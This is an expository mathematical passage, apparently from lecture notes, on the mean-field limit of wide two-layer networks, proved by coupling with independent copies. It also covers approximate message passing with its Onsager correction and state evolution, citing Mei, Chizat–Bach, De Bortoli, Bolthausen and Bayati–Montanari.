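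| How strong is the convergence? | An explicit error bound, with high probability | Almost sure, without a rate |

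## Proving the limit for wide networks by comparison with independent copies

Suppose we train the one-hidden-layer network $f(x)=\frac1m\sum_i\sigma(w_i^\top x)$ from the previous section by gradient flow on the squared loss. We want to show that when $m$ is large, its neurons at time $t$ behave like independent draws from a distribution $\mu_t$, which solves a deterministic equation. The proof compares each neuron with a hypothetical copy whose motion depends on $\mu_t$ instead of on the other neurons.

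### A neuron's velocity and the limiting equation

Expanding the square in the loss gives

$$R=\mathbb E\big[(y-f(x))^2\big]=\mathbb E[y^2]-\frac2m\sum_iF(w_i)+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j}U(w_i,w_j),$$

with $F(w)=\mathbb E[y\,\sigma(w^\top x)]$ and $U(w,w')=\mathbb E[\sigma(w^\top x)\sigma(w'^\top x)]$ as before. Differentiating with respect to $w_i$ and multiplying by $-m/2$ gives the velocity stated in the previous section. We now write it as $\dot w_i=b(w_i,\mu^m_t)$, where $\mu^m_t$ is the empirical distribution of the neurons and

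$$b(w,\mu)=\nabla F(w)-\int\nabla_1U(w,w')\,\mu(dw').$$

Putting the definitions of $F$ and $U$ back in, and writing $f_\mu(x)=\int\sigma(w^\top x)\,\mu(dw)$ for the output of a network with neuron distribution $\mu$, we get

$$b(w,\mu)=\mathbb E\big[(y-f_\mu(x))\,\sigma'(w^\top x)\,x\big].$$

So the other neurons affect neuron $i$ only through the current residual $y-f_\mu(x)$, which depends on the neurons' empirical distribution and not on which neuron has which parameters.

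In the limit, a neuron follows $\dot w=b(w,\mu_t)$, where $\mu_t$ is the distribution of $w$ at time $t$. For a smooth test function $\varphi$, the chain rule gives $\frac{d}{dt}\int\varphi\,d\mu_t=\int\nabla\varphi\cdot b(\cdot,\mu_t)\,d\mu_t$, and integrating by parts turns this into

$$\partial_t\mu_t=-\nabla\cdot\big(\mu_t\,b(\cdot,\mu_t)\big).$$

This is a continuity equation, in which a velocity field moves mass without creating or destroying any. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) call it the distributional dynamics in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*.

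The same computation works for $\mu^m_t$, so the finite network solves the equation exactly. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove this for a more general class of losses. The width therefore affects the dynamics only through the starting distribution, which consists of $m$ points for the finite network and is $\mu_0$ for the infinite one.

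### Why it is a gradient flow in Wasserstein-2 distance

Ordinary gradient descent with a small step $\tau$ minimises the loss, to first order, plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance moved, divided by $\tau$. The mean-field equation does this for distributions. Given $\mu_t$, the distribution $\mu_{t+\tau}$ approximately minimises

$$R(\mu)+\frac1\tau W_2(\mu,\mu_t)^2 .$$

We can check this by moving the neurons at $w$ by a small displacement $h(w)$, which changes the loss by $-2\int b\cdot h\,d\mu_t$ to first order. If each neuron goes to its own new position, the squared transport cost is $\int|h|^2d\mu_t$. Minimising $-2b\cdot h+|h|^2/\tau$ at each $w$ gives $h=\tau b$, so the neurons move with velocity $b$ and the loss falls at rate $2\int|b|^2d\mu_t$. Because $b$ is a gradient in $w$, moving each neuron by $\tau b$ is an optimal transport plan for small $\tau$ if $b$ is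 smooth enough.

The flow may not reach a global minimum, even though the loss is a convex function of $\mu$ because $U$ is positive semidefinite. Convexity concerns mixtures, in which mass vanishes from one place and appears in another, while the flow can only move mass continuously. Mei and colleagues give the example of neurons in two separate regions. As long as no neuron leaves its region, the fraction in each is constant. The flow stops when $b=0$ wherever there are neurons, but at a global minimum it must also be impossible to lower the loss by putting a little mass somewhere else. Chizat and Bach showed that the flow converges to a global minimum if it converges at all, provided that the loss has a certain homogeneity in the parameters and the initial distribution is spread out enough.

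### The coupling

The argument is due to Sznitman. Suppose that the starting weights are independent draws from $\mu_0$, that $\nabla F$ and $\nabla_1U$ are Lipschitz with constant $L$ in each argument, and that $|\nabla_1U|\le B$. For each neuron define a copy $\bar w_i$ by

$$\bar w_i(0)=w_i(0),\qquad \dot{\bar w}_i=b(\bar w_i,\mu_t).$$

Since $\mu_t$ is deterministic, the only randomness in $\bar w_i(t)$ comes from $w_i(0)$. The copies are therefore independent at every time, and each has distribution $\mu_t$.

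Let $\Delta_i=w_i-\bar w_i$, which is zero at the start. Adding and subtracting the velocity that copy $i$ would have among the other copies gives

$$\dot\Delta_i=\underbrace{\nabla F(w_i)-\nabla F(\bar w_i)-\frac1m\sum_j\big(\nabla_1U(w_i,w_j)-\nabla_1U(\bar w_i,\bar w_j)\big)}_{\text{Lipschitz part}}-S_i,$$

$$S_i=\frac1m\sum_j\Big(\nabla_1U(\bar w_i,\bar w_j)-\int\nabla_1U(\bar w_i,w')\,\mu_t(dw')\Big).$$

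The Lipschitz part compares the same function at nearby points, so its length is at most $2L|\Delta_i|+\frac Lm\sum_j|\Delta_j|$.

The sampling error $S_i$ contains only copies. Hold $\bar w_i$ fixed. The $m-1$ terms with $j\ne i$ are then independent vectors with mean zero and mean square at most $B^2$, and the term with $j=i$ has length at most $2B$. All cross terms have expectation zero, hence

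$$\mathbb E|S_i|^2\le\frac{(m-1)B^2+4B^2}{m^2}\le\frac{4B^2}m .$$

This step would fail for the real neurons, which are dependent, and that is the reason for introducing the copies.

Let $g(t)=(\mathbb E|\Delta_i(t)|^2)^{1/2}$, which by exchangeability is the same for every $i$. Integrating the two bounds gives

$$g(t)\le G(t):=\int_0^t\Big(3L\,g(s)+\frac{2B}{\sqrt m}\Big)ds .$$

The unknown $g$ is on both sides. Gronwall's inequality deals with this. The derivative of $G$ is $3Lg+2B/\sqrt m$, which is at most $3LG+2B/\sqrt m$, so $G$ grows no faster than the solution of the differential equation with equality:

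$$g(t)\le G(t)\le\frac{2B}{3L\sqrt m}\big(e^{3Lt}-1\big).$$

For fixed $t$, each neuron is within order $1/\sqrt m$ of its copy. With $L=B=1$ and 10,000 neurons, the bound is 0.13 at $t=1$ and rises to 2.7 at $t=2$ because of the exponential.

It remains to pass to distributions. Matching neuron $i$ with copy $i$ is one way to transport $\mu^m_t$ to the empirical distribution $\bar\mu^m_t$ of the copies, so

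$$W_2(\mu^m_t,\bar\mu^m_t)^2\le\frac1m\sum_i|\Delta_i(t)|^2,$$

and the right side has expectation $g(t)^2$. The copies are independent draws from $\mu_t$. If $\mu_0$ has a finite second moment, so does $\mu_t$, and by the law of large numbers $\bar\mu^m_t$ converges weakly to $\mu_t$ along with its second moment. Hence $W_2(\bar\mu^m_t,\mu_t)\to0$, and the triangle inequality gives $W_2(\mu^m_t,\mu_t)\to0$.

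$G(t)$ also bounds the root-mean-square of the largest gap $|\Delta_i(s)|$ over $s\le t$, because a gap can't exceed the integral of the speed at which it changes. The same matching therefore works for finite-time tuples and for whole paths. The joint law of any $k$ neurons is within $W_2$ distance $\sqrt k\,G(t)$ of the law of $k$ independent draws from $\mu_t$, which is Kac's chaos with a rate.

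### An example with a linear activation

Let $\sigma(z)=z$, let $x$ be a number with $\mathbb E[x^2]=1$ and $\mathbb E[xy]=c$, and let the starting weights have variance 1. Then $b(w,\mu)=c-\int w'\mu(dw')$, so all the neurons have the same velocity, $c$ minus their mean. The real mean starts at the sample average of the initial weights, which differs from the true average by some amount $s$ of order $1/\sqrt m$. The difference between the real mean and the limiting mean is $se^{-t}$, and integrating it gives

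$$\Delta_i(t)=-(1-e^{-t})\,s .$$

Every neuron has the same gap to its copy, with root-mean-square $(1-e^{-t})/\sqrt m$. The general argument, with the constants for this case, gives the upper bound $(e^t-1)/\sqrt m$. At $t=5$ the bound is $147/\sqrt m$, while the true value is $0.99/\sqrt m$. The bound is loose because the interaction shrinks the gap here, but the absolute values in the Lipschitz part of the proof count it as enlarging the gap.

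### Which assumptions do the work

The independence of the starting weights matters only for the sampling error and the final law of large numbers, and one can do without it. Start two solutions of the mean-field equation from $\mu_0$ and $\nu_0$, pair their neurons by the cheapest transport plan, and repeat the Gronwall step. There is no sampling error this time, and the result is

$$W_2(\mu_t,\nu_t)\le e^{3Lt}\,W_2(\mu_0,\nu_0).$$

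Taking $\nu_0=\mu^m_0$ proves the limit again, for any starting weights whose empirical distribution converges in $W_2$, including those in a checkpoint. This is the continuity that Gottlieb's criterion requires. Chizat and Bach prove convergence under weaker smoothness assumptions, without a rate. The copies are still useful because in high dimension the $W_2$ distance between $m$ draws and their source shrinks far more slowly than $1/\sqrt m$, whereas the gap between a neuron and its copy does not have this slowdown.

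The Lipschitz condition is the restrictive one. It fails when the output weights are trainable, because a neuron with output weight $a_i$ contributes $a_i\sigma(w_i^\top x)$, and the gradients then grow with $a_i$. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) handles this case by first bounding $a_i$. The velocity of $a_i$ is the average of the residual times a bounded activation, and the mean squared residual never increases under gradient flow, so $|a_i|$ grows at most linearly in time. The Lipschitz constant up to time $t$ is then of order $(1+t)^2$ and its integral is of order $(1+t)^3$, so the factor in the bound worsens from $e^{KT}$ to $e^{KT^3}$, where $T$ is the training time and $K$ is a constant.

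$F$ and $U$ are often smooth even when the activation has a kink, because they average over the data. The exception for ReLU is near $w=0$. Glasgow and Bruna think their proof could be adapted to ReLU if the neurons stay on a sphere, but if neurons can come arbitrarily close to zero, the gradients are too unstable for their technique, even with Gaussian data.

Adding Gaussian noise does not make this argument harder, provided each neuron has its own noise. We give each copy the same noise as the original neuron, so the noise cancels in $\Delta_i$.

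### The theorems of 2018

Four groups independently proved versions of this limit in 2018. Chizat and Bach proved it for exact gradient flow. According to *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks* (De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues, 2020), Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden also proved it for exact gradient flow, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved it in the form of Kac's chaos.

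Mei and colleagues gave explicit error bounds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with one fresh sample per step,

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\varepsilon\,\big(y-f(x)\big)\,\sigma'(w_i^\top x)\,x ,$$

where $k$ steps correspond to time $k\varepsilon$. Up to logarithms and the usual exponential in the training time, their error is of order $\sqrt{d/m}+\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. The width must be much larger than the dimension, and the step size much smaller than $1/d$.

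They also tested the limit in a case they could solve. The task is to distinguish two Gaussian classes with the same mean but different spread, so no linear classifier works. The data distribution is rotationally symmetric, and if the initial weight distribution is too, $\mu_t$ remains so throughout training. The only unknown is then the distribution of the length $|w|$, which reduces the $d$-dimensional problem to a one-dimensional one. (The finite network doesn't allow this reduction, because a finite set of weight vectors can't be fully rotationally symmetric in two or more dimensions unless all of them are zero.) With $d=40$, 800 neurons, and standard deviations of 1.8 and 0.2 for the two classes, the histograms of $|w|$ during training closely matched the numerical solution.

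A second experiment used an activation that first falls and then rises, with $d=320$ and again 800 neurons. SGD reached a low or a high loss depending on whether the initial random weights were smaller or larger, and the one-dimensional equation tracked both runs. So the limit can also predict that training fails, and here it did so with a width only two and a half times the dimension.

### Step size, fresh samples and dimension

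The 2019 paper by Mei and colleagues removes the dimension from the condition on the width. It places three intermediate processes between the limit and SGD and bounds the difference between each consecutive pair. For fixed output weights and any fixed confidence level, the bounds on the change in loss up to time $T$ are as follows.

| Processes compared | Source of the difference | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
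| The limit and $m$ independent copies | Finite number of draws | $K\sqrt{\log(mT)/m}$ |
| The copies and gradient flow | Interaction between neurons | $Ke^{KT}\sqrt{\log(mT)/m}$ |
| Gradient flow and gradient descent | Finite step size | $Ke^{KT}\varepsilon$ |
| Gradient descent and SGD | One random sample per step | $Ke^{KT}\sqrt{T\varepsilon\,(d+\log m)}$ |

The second row comes from the coupling above. Its bound has a logarithm because the theorem controls the largest error over all neurons and times, whereas we controlled only the mean square. The dimension does not appear because the bound, like our $\mathbb E|S_i|^2$, depends on the length of $\nabla_1U$ and not on its number of coordinates.

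That only helps if the length itself does not grow with $d$. Suppose that $|\sigma|$ and $|\sigma'|$ are at most $C$ and that $x$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The length of $\nabla_1U$ is its largest component along any unit vector $v$, and

$$\big|\mathbb E[\sigma'(w^\top x)\,\sigma(w'^\top x)\,v^\top x]\big|\le C^2\,\mathbb E|v^\top x|\le C^2 ,$$

whatever the dimension. For data with a few very strong directions, the constant would be larger.

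Before averaging over the data, however, a single sample's gradient has length of order $\sqrt d$, which gives the last row. Given the past, an SGD step equals a gradient descent step on average, so the errors of different steps are uncorrelated. There are $T/\varepsilon$ of them, each of size about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, and they add up to about $\varepsilon\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}=\sqrt{T\varepsilon d}$. Only smaller steps reduce this total, since each step uses the same sample for every neuron and adding neurons therefore doesn't help. With $d=1000$ and $T=1$, the step size has to be well below 0.001 for the error to be small, which means well over a thousand samples.

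In a variant of the two-Gaussians task where only some directions carry information, the new bounds reduce the sufficient number of neurons from order $d$ to a constant, while the number of samples stays at order $d$. For SGD with added noise and trainable output weights, however, $a_i$ has no deterministic bound, and the estimate again needs a width much larger than the dimension. It also covers only training times that grow more slowly than $\log\log m$.

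### Step sizes that do not shrink with the width

In all these results the sampling noise disappears in the limit. De Bortoli and colleagues studied larger steps. For a constant learning rate, their step size in mean-field time units is $\gamma m^{\beta-1}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The 2018 results correspond to $\beta=0$. At $\beta=1$ the step size is $\gamma$ at every width.

They replace SGD by a diffusion with the same drift $b$ and the same noise covariance $\Sigma$ for each neuron, and then use the coupling. For $\beta<1$ the limit is the deterministic flow from before, and with minibatches of $M$ samples the mean squared gap between a neuron and its copy is at most a constant times

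$$\frac{m^{-(1-\beta)}}M+\frac1m .$$

With $\beta=0.75$, 10,000 neurons and batches of 100, the first term is 0.001 and the second 0.0001, so the leftover noise dominates. For $\beta=1$ the noise survives, and a typical neuron follows

$$dw=b(w,\mu_t)\,dt+\sqrt{\gamma\,\Sigma(w,\mu_t)/M}\;dB ,$$

with a mean squared gap of order $1/m$.

(Their proof that the empirical distribution converges has a gap. It bounds the distance from the real neurons to the limit by the distance from the real neurons to their copies. If the neurons never moved, this would make $m$ random draws identical to the distribution they came from. Adding the law of large numbers for the copies repairs it.)

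A more serious problem with the second regime is that the diffusion gives each neuron its own independent Brownian motion, whereas in SGD all neurons react to the same minibatch. In the linear example, the SGD update is $\varepsilon(y-f(x))x$ for every neuron. With noisy labels and a fixed step size, the mean of the neurons then fluctuates by an amount that doesn't depend on $m$, so the empirical distribution stays random and the neurons do not become independent. The choice of samples plays the same role as the bias of the coin in the first section. For $\beta<1$ the noise vanishes in the limit, and so does this difference between the diffusion and SGD. For $\beta=1$ the theorem holds for the diffusion, but I would not expect it to carry over to SGD without conditioning on the sequence of samples. The paper leaves the extension to discrete SGD for future work.

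Their experiment on the two regimes can't settle this. They gave a million neurons identical initial weights and trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. A chosen weight ended at the same value in all seven runs for $\beta=0.75$ and at different values for $\beta=1$, so the noise does persist at $\beta=1$. But under their SGD recursion, neurons with equal weights receive equal updates and stay equal, whereas the limiting diffusion would spread them out within a single run. The plot only compares runs, and runs would differ whether the noise was shared by all neurons or independent for each.

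On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, networks with 5,000 neurons reached a test accuracy of 56.5% with $\beta=1$ and 55.5% with $\beta=0.75$. The gain was also about one point with 50,000 neurons. De Bortoli and colleagues attribute the gain to a regularising effect of the noise. That may be right, but they compare runs at equal mean-field time, and with 5,000 neurons the smaller steps at $\beta=0.75$ mean about eight times as many updates.

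### Training on a fixed dataset

The bound for SGD relies on fresh samples being independent of the current weights. With a fixed training set, the weights soon depend on the samples, so the average gradient over those samples is no longer an unbiased estimate of the population gradient at the current weights.

One solution is to take the expectations in $F$ and $U$ over the training set, as the 2019 paper allows. The coupling proof for gradient flow still works without changes. But $\mu_t$ then depends on the dataset, and the theorem shows only that a very wide network trains like an infinitely wide one on the same data, not how well either will perform on new data.

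Glasgow and Bruna keep the population limit and bound the error in the gradient uniformly over all weights, so the bound holds however the weights depend on the samples. Up to logarithms, this adds an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ to each neuron's velocity, where $d$ is the dimension and $n$ is the number of samples. With a hundred samples per dimension, that is 0.1 times a constant. In the proportional limit, where $n/d$ stays fixed, the bound does not go to zero at any width.

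## Why shared training data need a different proof, and how message passing supplies it

The coupling proof for wide networks works because a neuron responds to the others only through an average. Coordinates that train on a fixed dataset interact differently. Take a single parameter vector and gradient descent with step size $\eta$,

$$\theta^{s+1}=\theta^s-\frac\eta\delta X^\top\ell(X\theta^s),$$

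where the $n\times d$ data matrix $X$ has independent entries of variance $1/d$. Coordinate $j$ contributes $x_{ij}\theta_j$ to the prediction $r_i$ on sample $i$. This shifts $\ell(r_i)$ by about $\ell'(r_i)x_{ij}\theta_j$, and the shift returns to coordinate $j$ multiplied by $x_{ij}$ once more. Over all samples, the effect of coordinate $j$ on its own gradient is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}^2\,\ell'(r_i)\,\theta_j\;\approx\;\delta\cdot\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\ell'(r_i)\Big)\theta_j .$$

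Each $x_{ij}^2$ is about $1/d$, but all $n$ of them are positive, so they add up to about $\delta$. In the wide network, the influence of a neuron on itself through one other neuron is of order $1/m^2$, so the total over $m$ neurons is only of order $1/m$.

Each step reuses the same $x_{ij}$, so the gradient at any time depends on the coordinate's entire past. A copy driven only by a deterministic field and fresh noise lacks this dependence, so it follows the wrong process.

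### Multiplying twice by the same matrix

The effect appears even with one matrix and no training. Let $W$ be a symmetric $d\times d$ Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance $1/d$ off the diagonal and $2/d$ on it. The larger diagonal variance simplifies some formulas and does not change the limits. Let $\mathbf 1$ be the vector of ones. Each entry of $g=W\mathbf 1$ is a sum of $d$ independent Gaussians with total variance close to 1, so the entries of $g$ look like standard Gaussian draws.

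Now multiply by $W$ again. With a fresh matrix $W'$, independent of $g$, the entries of $W'g$ would be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\|g\|^2/d\approx1$. To see what happens with the same matrix, split off the part of $g_j$ that comes from coordinate $i$:

$$g_j=W_{ji}+g_j^{(i)},\qquad g_j^{(i)}=\sum_{k\ne i}W_{jk}.$$

Up to a term of order $1/\sqrt d$ from $j=i$,

$$(Wg)_i=\sum_jW_{ij}^2+\sum_jW_{ij}\,g_j^{(i)} .$$

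The first sum converges to 1. In the second, the $g_j^{(i)}$ don't involve row $i$ of $W$, so conditional on them the sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance about 1. The entries of $W(W\mathbf 1)$ therefore have mean 1 and second moment 2, whereas the calculation with a fresh matrix gives mean 0 and second moment 1. Subtracting the vector $\mathbf 1$ leaves standard Gaussian entries. They are also uncorrelated with $g$, because conditional on the $g_j^{(i)}$ the covariance of entry $i$ with $g_i=\sum_jW_{ij}$ is about $\frac1d\sum_jg_j^{(i)}$, which tends to 0.

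Different coordinates of $W(W\mathbf 1)$ are still asymptotically independent, so propagation of chaos holds here. What fails is the prediction of the limit.

The error grows with each multiplication. Set $h^0=\mathbf 1$ and $h^1=W\mathbf 1$, and continue with $h^{t+1}=Wh^t-h^{t-1}$. In the limit, the entries of $h^1,h^2,\dots$ are standard Gaussians, independent of each other across iterations. Substituting $Wh^t=h^{t+1}+h^{t-1}$ repeatedly gives the powers of $W$:

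| Vector | In terms of the $h^t$ | Second moment of an entry | With a fresh matrix each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $W\mathbf 1$ | $h^1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $W^2\mathbf 1$ | $h^2+\mathbf 1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $W^3\mathbf 1$ | $h^3+2h^1$ | 5 | 1 |
| $W^4\mathbf 1$ | $h^4+3h^2+2\cdot\mathbf 1$ | 14 | 1 |

After ten multiplications the true value is 16,796. (These are the Catalan numbers, which are also the even moments of the semicircle law for the eigenvalues of $W$, as they should be.)

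*An iterative construction of solutions of the TAP equations* (Bolthausen, 2012) compares the returning term to the correction in Itô's stochastic calculus, where the squares of many small random increments also add up to something of order one. Physicists use the name "cavity method" for removing coordinate $i$ and then accounting for its return. *On convergence of the cavity and Bolthausen's TAP iterations* (Chen and Tang, 2020) proves that an iteration built from these cavity equations is asymptotically the same as the corrected iteration below.

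### Approximate message passing

Suppose one applies a function $f$ to each entry between the two multiplications. Since $f(g_j)\approx f(g_j^{(i)})+f'(g_j^{(i)})W_{ji}$, the term that returns to coordinate $i$ is now $\sum_jW_{ij}^2f'(g_j^{(i)})$, which is close to the average derivative of $f$. Approximate message passing (AMP) subtracts it at every step. Starting from a vector $m^0$ that is independent of $W$, with $m^{-1}=0$, the iteration is

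$$h^{t+1}=Wm^t-\lambda_t\,m^{t-1},\qquad m^t=f_t(h^t),\qquad \lambda_t=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^df_t'(h_i^t).$$

The subtracted vector is called the correction term, or Onsager term. It is a multiple of $m^{t-1}$ because $W$ multiplied $m^{t-1}$ one step earlier, and multiplying by $W$ again produces a component along that vector.

State evolution gives the limit. The values $(h_i^1,\dots,h_i^t)$ of a typical coordinate behave like a Gaussian vector $(H^1,\dots,H^t)$ with mean zero and

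$$\operatorname{Cov}(H^{s+1},H^{t+1})=\mathbb E\big[M^sM^t\big],\qquad M^t=f_t(H^t),$$

where $M^0$ has the limiting distribution of the entries of $m^0$. The covariances of the first $t$ iterates determine those of the next one, so one can fill in the covariance matrix row by row, with no reference to $d$.

If every step used a fresh matrix and no correction, each $H^t$ would have the same variance as in AMP, but different iterates would be uncorrelated. So the correction gives each iterate the simple law it would have with fresh matrices, but the iterates remain dependent, and that dependence needs its own formula.

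Bolthausen's iteration shows why this dependence matters. He was studying the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a model of a magnet with random interactions, and wanted to solve equations for the average orientation of each spin. His function is $f(x)=\tanh(\beta x+c)$, where $\beta$ is the interaction strength and $c$ an external field, and he chose the start so that the mean square of the entries of $m^t$ is asymptotically the same number $q$ at every iteration. From the histogram of a single iterate, the algorithm appears to have converged at once. But the mean squared difference between successive iterates is $2(q-\rho_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is the limiting average of $m_i^tm_i^{t+1}$. Bolthausen proves that $\rho_t\to q$ if

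$$\beta^2\,\mathbb E\big[\cosh^{-4}(\beta\sqrt q\,Z+c)\big]\le1,\qquad Z\sim N(0,1).$$

If the interactions are too strong for this, $\rho_t$ tends to a smaller value, and the vector keeps moving while its histogram stays the same. State evolution correctly describes any fixed number of iterations, whether or not they converge.

For a data matrix there are two populations, coordinates and samples, and each multiplication needs its own correction:

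$$b^t=Xq^t-\lambda_t\,p^{t-1},\qquad a^{t+1}=X^\top p^t-\xi_t\,q^t,\qquad q^t=f_t(a^t),\quad p^t=g_t(b^t),$$

$$\lambda_t=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^df_t'(a_j^t),\qquad \xi_t=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^ng_t'(b_i^t).$$

Each $a^t$ has one entry per coordinate, and each $b^t$ has one per sample. Their limits $A^t$ and $B^t$ are Gaussian with $\operatorname{Cov}(B^s,B^t)=\mathbb E[Q^sQ^t]$ and $\operatorname{Cov}(A^{s+1},A^{t+1})=\delta\,\mathbb E[P^sP^t]$. The functions may also depend on fixed quantities such as the label noise of sample $i$ or the true parameter of coordinate $j$.

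Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, apply this to estimating $\theta^*$ from $y=X\theta^*+w$, where the noise $w$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\delta=1$ and let the entries of $\theta^*$ be standard Gaussians. The algorithm starts at $\theta^0=0$ and repeats

$$z^t=y-X\theta^t+c_{t-1}z^{t-1},\qquad \theta^{t+1}=c_t\,(\theta^t+X^\top z^t),$$

where the last term of $z^t$ is the correction. According to state evolution, the entries of $\theta^t+X^\top z^t$ behave like $\theta_j^*+\tau_tZ$, the true values plus independent Gaussian noise. The best shrinkage factor is then $c_t=1/(1+\tau_t^2)$, and

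$$\tau_0^2=\sigma^2+1,\qquad \tau_{t+1}^2=\sigma^2+\frac{\tau_t^2}{1+\tau_t^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, the mean squared error per coordinate starts at 1 and then falls to 0.556, 0.446 and 0.410. It converges to 0.390, the error of the best linear estimator.

This prediction does not apply without the correction. Bayati and Montanari cite numerical studies of iterative soft thresholding, which sets small entries to zero, shrinks the others and has no correction term. It behaves very differently from the corrected version, and state evolution does not describe it even in the limit.

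### The conditioning argument

The distribution of the first product $Wm^0$ is easy to find because $m^0$ is independent of $W$. Later vectors $m^t$ depend on $W$ in a complicated way. Bolthausen's idea was to find the distribution of $W$ given the iterates so far, instead of the distribution of the iterates given $W$. After $t$ steps, all we learn about $W$ from the iterates is the products $Wm^0,\dots,Wm^{t-1}$, which are linear functions of its entries. A Gaussian vector conditioned on linear functions of itself is a known vector plus an independent Gaussian in the remaining directions.

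Here is the first nontrivial step, with $m^0=\mathbf 1$. Given $W\mathbf 1=g$,

$$W=\frac1d\big(g\mathbf 1^\top+\mathbf 1g^\top\big)-\frac{\mathbf 1^\top g}{d^2}\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+P\widetilde WP,\qquad P=I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $\widetilde W$ is an independent copy of $W$. (Multiplying by $\mathbf 1$ returns $g$, as it must.) Now apply this to $m^1=f(g)$:

$$Wm^1=\Big(\frac1d\sum_if(g_i)\Big)g+\Big(\frac1d\sum_ig_if(g_i)\Big)\mathbf 1+P\widetilde WPm^1+\text{a vanishing term}.$$

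The coefficient of $\mathbf 1$ converges to $\mathbb E[Zf(Z)]$ for a standard Gaussian $Z$. Integration by parts turns this into $\mathbb E[f'(Z)]$, which is the limit of $\lambda_1$. So the second term is $\lambda_1m^0$, and the correction removes it. With $\alpha=\mathbb E[f(Z)]$, what remains is

$$h^2\approx\alpha\,h^1+\widetilde W(m^1-\alpha\mathbf 1).$$

The first part is a multiple of an earlier Gaussian iterate. The second is a fresh Gaussian vector whose entries have variance $\mathbb E[f(Z)^2]-\alpha^2$. The total variance is $\mathbb E[f(Z)^2]$ and the covariance with $h^1$ is $\alpha$, and both match state evolution.

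Later steps go the same way. Write $\langle u,v\rangle=\frac1d\sum_iu_iv_i$ and split the current vector into its projection on the earlier ones and an orthogonal remainder,

$$m^t=\sum_{s<t}\alpha_sm^s+m_\perp .$$

For the projection we know the product exactly, because $Wm^s=h^{s+1}+\lambda_sm^{s-1}$. It is

$$\sum_{s<t}\alpha_sh^{s+1}+\sum_{s<t}\alpha_s\lambda_sm^{s-1}.$$

For the remainder we know only how $Wm_\perp$ overlaps with the earlier vectors. By symmetry of $W$, and since $m_\perp$ is orthogonal to $m^{s-1}$,

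$$\langle m^s,Wm_\perp\rangle=\langle Wm^s,m_\perp\rangle=\langle h^{s+1},m_\perp\rangle .$$

Stein's lemma extends the integration by parts to two jointly Gaussian variables $U$ and $V$ with mean zero: $\mathbb E[U\varphi(V)]=\mathbb E[UV]\,\mathbb E[\varphi'(V)]$. Applied to the Gaussian limits of the earlier iterates, it gives $\langle h^{s+1},m^r\rangle\approx\lambda_r\langle m^s,m^{r-1}\rangle$. Hence for every $s<t$,

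$$\langle m^s,Wm_\perp\rangle\approx\Big\langle m^s,\;\lambda_tm^{t-1}-\sum_{r<t}\alpha_r\lambda_rm^{r-1}\Big\rangle .$$

The vector on the right is a combination of $m^0,\dots,m^{t-1}$, so it must be the projection of $Wm_\perp$ onto their span. Adding the two known parts, the sums with $\alpha_s\lambda_s$ cancel and only $\lambda_tm^{t-1}$ is left over, which is exactly the correction term. Therefore

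$$h^{t+1}\approx\sum_{s<t}\alpha_sh^{s+1}+\widetilde Wm_\perp ,$$

again a combination of earlier Gaussian iterates and a fresh one. Its covariance with $h^{r+1}$ is $\sum_s\alpha_s\langle m^s,m^r\rangle=\langle m^t,m^r\rangle$, which completes the induction.

Most of the work in a full proof is justifying the approximations. Bayati and Montanari show by induction that the inner products converge, that the moments of the iterates stay bounded, and that $m_\perp$ does not shrink to zero, which could make the coefficients $\alpha_s$ grow without bound.

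### From averages to Wasserstein-2 convergence

Bayati and Montanari state their theorem with a particular class of test functions. A function $\varphi$ is pseudo-Lipschitz of order $k$ if, for some constant $L$,

$$|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)|\le L\,\big(1+|x|^{k-1}+|y|^{k-1}\big)\,|x-y| .$$

For $k=1$ this is the usual Lipschitz condition. For $k=2$ the slope may grow linearly, so the function may grow quadratically.

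The theorem assumes that $X$ has independent Gaussian entries, that the functions $f_t$ and $g_t$ are Lipschitz, and that $n/d$ tends to a constant. The empirical distributions of the starting vector, the true parameter and the noise must converge, together with their moments of order $2k-2$. Then for every fixed $t$ and every pseudo-Lipschitz $\varphi$ of order $k\ge2$, almost surely,

$$\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\varphi\big(a_j^1,\dots,a_j^t,\theta_j^*\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\,\varphi\big(A^1,\dots,A^t,\Theta^*\big),$$

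where $\Theta^*$ has the limiting distribution of the true parameter's entries and is independent of the Gaussian vector. The same holds for the sample side. (Their separate theorem for symmetric matrices has an extra $f$ inside the limit, apparently a misprint.)

Taking $k=2$ is enough for convergence in $W_2$. Bounded Lipschitz functions are pseudo-Lipschitz of order 2, and they determine weak convergence. The function $|x|^2$ is also in the class, because

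$$\big||x|^2-|y|^2\big|\le(|x|+|y|)\,|x-y| ,$$

so the second moments converge too. As the first section showed, weak convergence and convergence of second moments together amount to convergence in $W_2$. And since $\varphi$ takes the whole tuple $(a_j^1,\dots,a_j^t,\theta_j^*)$ as its argument, the convergence is that of the joint distribution over iterations.

Convergence in $W_2$ implies convergence of $\mathbb E\varphi$ for every pseudo-Lipschitz function $\varphi$ of order 2. If $U$ and $V$ have two given distributions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds $|\mathbb E\varphi(U)-\mathbb E\varphi(V)|$ by $L\,\big(\mathbb E(1+|U|+|V|)^2\big)^{1/2}$ times the root-mean-square distance between $U$ and $V$, and this distance equals $W_2$ under the optimal coupling.

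Bayati and Montanari also prove that any fixed number of coordinates, picked at random, are independent in the limit. This property, which they call a decoupling principle, is Kac's chaos. Their proof uses the repeated-indices argument from the first section.

### Gradient descent as message passing

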